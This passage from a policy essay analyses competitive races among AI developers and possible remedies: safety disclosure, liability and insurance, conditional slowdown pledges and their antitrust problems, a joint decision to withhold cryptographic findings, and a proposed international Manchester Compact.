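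The main audience for safety data may therefore be a few expert buyers and officials. A large hospital group can read a trial report, and a city can compare crash rates before it lets a taxi service use its airport. If these buyers and officials insist on good evidence, customers who never read a safety report will benefit too.

Even well-informed buyers may not care enough about the risks a product poses to other people. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. A driver who accepts the risk of such a fault to save money also accepts it for passengers, pedestrians and other drivers.

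Companies object that disclosure puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because one that reports every minor incident looks worse than one that reports only serious ones. Common definitions and compulsory reporting would remove most of that disadvantage. Some details, such as how to get past a model's safeguards, are too dangerous to publish, but a developer can still give them to a regulator. US airlines already pool safety data with the Federal Aviation Administration so that one airline can learn from another's near miss.

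### Making developers pay for harm

Liability gives a careless developer a reason to wait even if it has never seen its product fail. Choi and colleagues work out how much a company with no competitors should pay for harm its product causes. Suppose a safe product brings the company a profit of 1 and its customers a further benefit of 1. The company receives half the total benefit, so it should pay half the total harm. Its gains and losses are then half of society's, so it will want to launch whenever society would gain.

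But competitors may still race when damages are at this level, because each also wants to take customers from the other. In the earlier example of two racing firms, the formulas imply that raising damages from 1 to 1.2 would make waiting the better choice for each firm, whatever its rival did. However, damages this high could also discourage a company with no rivals from launching a product that would do more good than harm.

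Courts are slow to impose these costs. The Miami verdict against Tesla came more than six years after the crash, and an appeals court could still overturn it. Cruise's fine for its false report was tiny compared with what General Motors had spent on the company. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fine did.

Liability works worst for catastrophes. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets is considering a release that has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage and will otherwise earn $2 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion and the expected profit is $1.9 billion. But the developer can lose no more than the $10 billion it owns, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion and it launches. Small companies have even less to lose, which fits Ringleb and Wiggins's finding that liability was associated with the entry of small firms into hazardous work.

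Compulsory insurance would answer part of this objection. If the developer in the example had to insure against the full $100 billion, the premium would be at least $5 billion and the release would no longer make money. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect the product and charge careful companies less. Such insurance is realistic for driverless cars because crashes are common enough for insurers to set premiums. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base a premium, and one disaster could bankrupt an insurer that covered several developers.

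A tax on expected harm would collect money before any harm occurred. In Qi's example, it closes 54% of the gap between an unregulated race and the best outcome, but each firm still has a reason to launch before its rival. The tax also requires the government to estimate the danger of each system. Choi and colleagues cite a finding by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles that such taxes fall short because regulators can't see what developers believe about the risks.

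### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment binds a developer only if its rivals make the same promise. It addresses the fear that a company which slows down alone will lose its customers and achieve nothing. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation of this kind more likely:

- The developers trust one another.
- All of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A developer loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
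- A developer gains little by cheating on the others.
- All of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Making a pledge conditional mainly helps with the third, because a developer no longer has to go first. In Qi's model, credible pledges do almost as well as the best possible standard. But if a firm cannot check whether its rival is keeping a pledge, or cannot punish it for cheating, both firms ignore their pledges and race as before.

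It is hard to check whether companies are keeping an agreement to stop, because developers can train and use a model without telling anyone. Amodei has offered to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. This could help, since evaluators could confirm that a company had stopped without revealing its secrets to competitors. They would need this access at every company in the agreement.

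If a developer promises restraint only if every rival joins, any one rival can block it. If each of four rivals is 80% likely to join, independently of the others, all four join only 41% of the time. If the agreement needs at least three of them, it takes effect 82% of the time. The lower threshold makes the agreement much more likely to take effect, but it lets one developer stay out and carry on.

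The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's xAI and Google DeepMind seemed to reach something close to an agreement with Amodei on 12 September 2026, when they publicly backed his essay the day he published it (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips AI developers compete to buy, disagreed. His advice at a conference that week was to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

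Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued the companies. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of customers' subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, but object to rivals agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

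It is reasonable to suspect that developers who agree to hold back are acting as a cartel, even if the danger is real. In Choi and colleagues' race example, two firms earn more when both hold back than when both deploy, so a cartel would also choose the safer outcome. Qi's model has a similar tension, because extra competitors make firms release worse systems earlier. Bostrom and colleagues accept that helping powerful groups coordinate can harm everyone else, and give the example of a cartel of mafia bosses.

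AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debates whether the law already allows genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation on safety, which would make an exemption unnecessary.

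Whether an agreement between AI companies raises antitrust concerns probably depends mostly on what they agree to do. Companies that share test results or adopt a common test for dangerous abilities can each still release a safe model as soon as they are able. An agreement on release dates limits what customers can buy and looks much more like a cartel. A government that wanted a slower pace could avoid this problem by setting the dates itself.

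### Two rivals keep a discovery secret

Anthropic and OpenAI showed in December 2026 that rivals can hold back together without a conditional promise. In a joint statement on 5 December, they disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, decided not to publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

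The unilateralist's curse applies almost exactly here, because either company could have made the weaknesses public on its own. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar earlier case. Only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works until the late 1970s, when staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it. The staff believed that secrecy was making the Cold War worse. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise cannot stop a third developer from finding the same weaknesses, and according to the statement, "American labs are not the only research labs".

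Secrecy also has a drawback for the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that two companies and the officials they consult now privately know where the internet's cryptography fails. The statement names no affected algorithm, so bitcoin owners, for example, cannot tell whether the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures is safe. The National Security Agency also gave conflicting messages. It called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, but said in a statement with two other agencies that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

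The reply is that people can protect themselves without knowing the details, because anyone can switch to the newer "post-quantum" standards. These use different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the government coordinated their statements to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings.

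This is good evidence that leading rivals can cooperate to keep a dangerous discovery from spreading, but much weaker evidence that they would give up a profitable product. The companies gave up scientific credit, but neither had to withdraw a model or lose customers to the other. They also kept testing their models' cryptographic abilities, arguing that stopping legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

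### The Manchester Compact

National rules can recreate the original problem between countries. If every developer obeys its own government, a dangerous system still goes ahead wherever the most optimistic government allows it. An international agreement could prevent this, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to reach one during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, lists four aims for this Manchester Compact:

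- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third aims would spread disclosure and outside checks across borders. None of the four aims mentions a licence, a limit on development or a penalty, though the details are still to come. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

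The standards will be hard to write. The institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An agreement can't require tests that haven't been invented, but it could require companies to report what they know.

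Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) identifies the main political obstacle, which is that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. Choi and colleagues also think avoiding a global race may depend on those two countries, and they compare the task to US-Soviet cooperation on nuclear risks. In September, according to Parekh, neither government took up Amodei's proposal. The G20 works by consensus, so a reluctant member could weaken or block the compact.

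Britain's position is also partly conditional. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. This could spare British companies stricter rules than their competitors face, but if every country waits for the others, none will have a law. Britain has meanwhile offered the institute's testing expertise to other countries, and that offer doesn't depend on agreement at the G20.

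### Deploying in order to lead

Some developers argue that they need to release powerful models because only companies at the frontier can influence how others behave. A leading developer can study the most capable systems, attract the best researchers and show customers that safeguards don't ruin a product. Rivals then have a reason to copy that developer, as in Amodei's "Race to the Top". On this view, if Anthropic stopped releasing powerful models, its researchers and customers would go to companies that care less about safety.

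Anthropic's safety framework is the best evidence for this argument, because other companies adopted the practice and lawmakers wrote it into law. But METR, which introduced the idea, sells no models, and Anthropic gained credibility with safety researchers by holding back its first model. A developer may need a leading model to persuade competitors to follow a norm, but it doesn't need one to propose the norm, and governments can enforce it.

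The objection to deploying in order to lead is that it intensifies the race it is supposed to make safer. In Qi's model, adding a third firm brings the first release forward from 0.38 to 0.17 and cuts the system's quality from 32% to 16% of the maximum. The third firm is as impatient as the other two, so these figures overstate the effect of a careful newcomer. But rivals respond to a new competitor's products whatever its intentions, as Google did when ChatGPT appeared.

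The argument is also convenient for the company making it. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A company that wants to make AI safer and one that only wants to make money would both try to stay ahead, so staying ahead is not evidence of good motives.

How a developer uses its lead is more informative. If it leads to improve norms, it should use some of that lead to test for longer, publish safety methods that rivals can copy, and support binding rules that would also slow it down. If it always says its lead is too small to use for safety, it is simply racing. Anthropic has taken some of these safety steps, most recently by delaying the training of its latest model, but it also dropped its commitment to pause when it was among the leading developers.

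### Which link each remedy breaks

The claim is a chain, so breaking any one of its links would be enough to stop it.

| Remedy | Link it breaks | How |
|---|---|---|
| Group decisions | The least cautious set the norms | One optimist can no longer deploy alone |
| Permission before release | The least cautious set the norms | Products that fail the test never become normal |
| Disclosure | Restraint costs influence | A careful developer can prove that its product is safer |
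| Liability and insurance | Only expertise brings restraint | A newcomer that must pay for harm also has a reason to wait |
| Conditional commitments | Restraint costs influence | Rivals slow down at the same time |
| Manchester Compact | The least cautious set the norms | Developers could no longer escape checks by moving to a more permissive country |

A developer that deploys in order to lead breaks none of these links. It accepts that restraint reduces its influence, and gives up some restraint to keep that influence.
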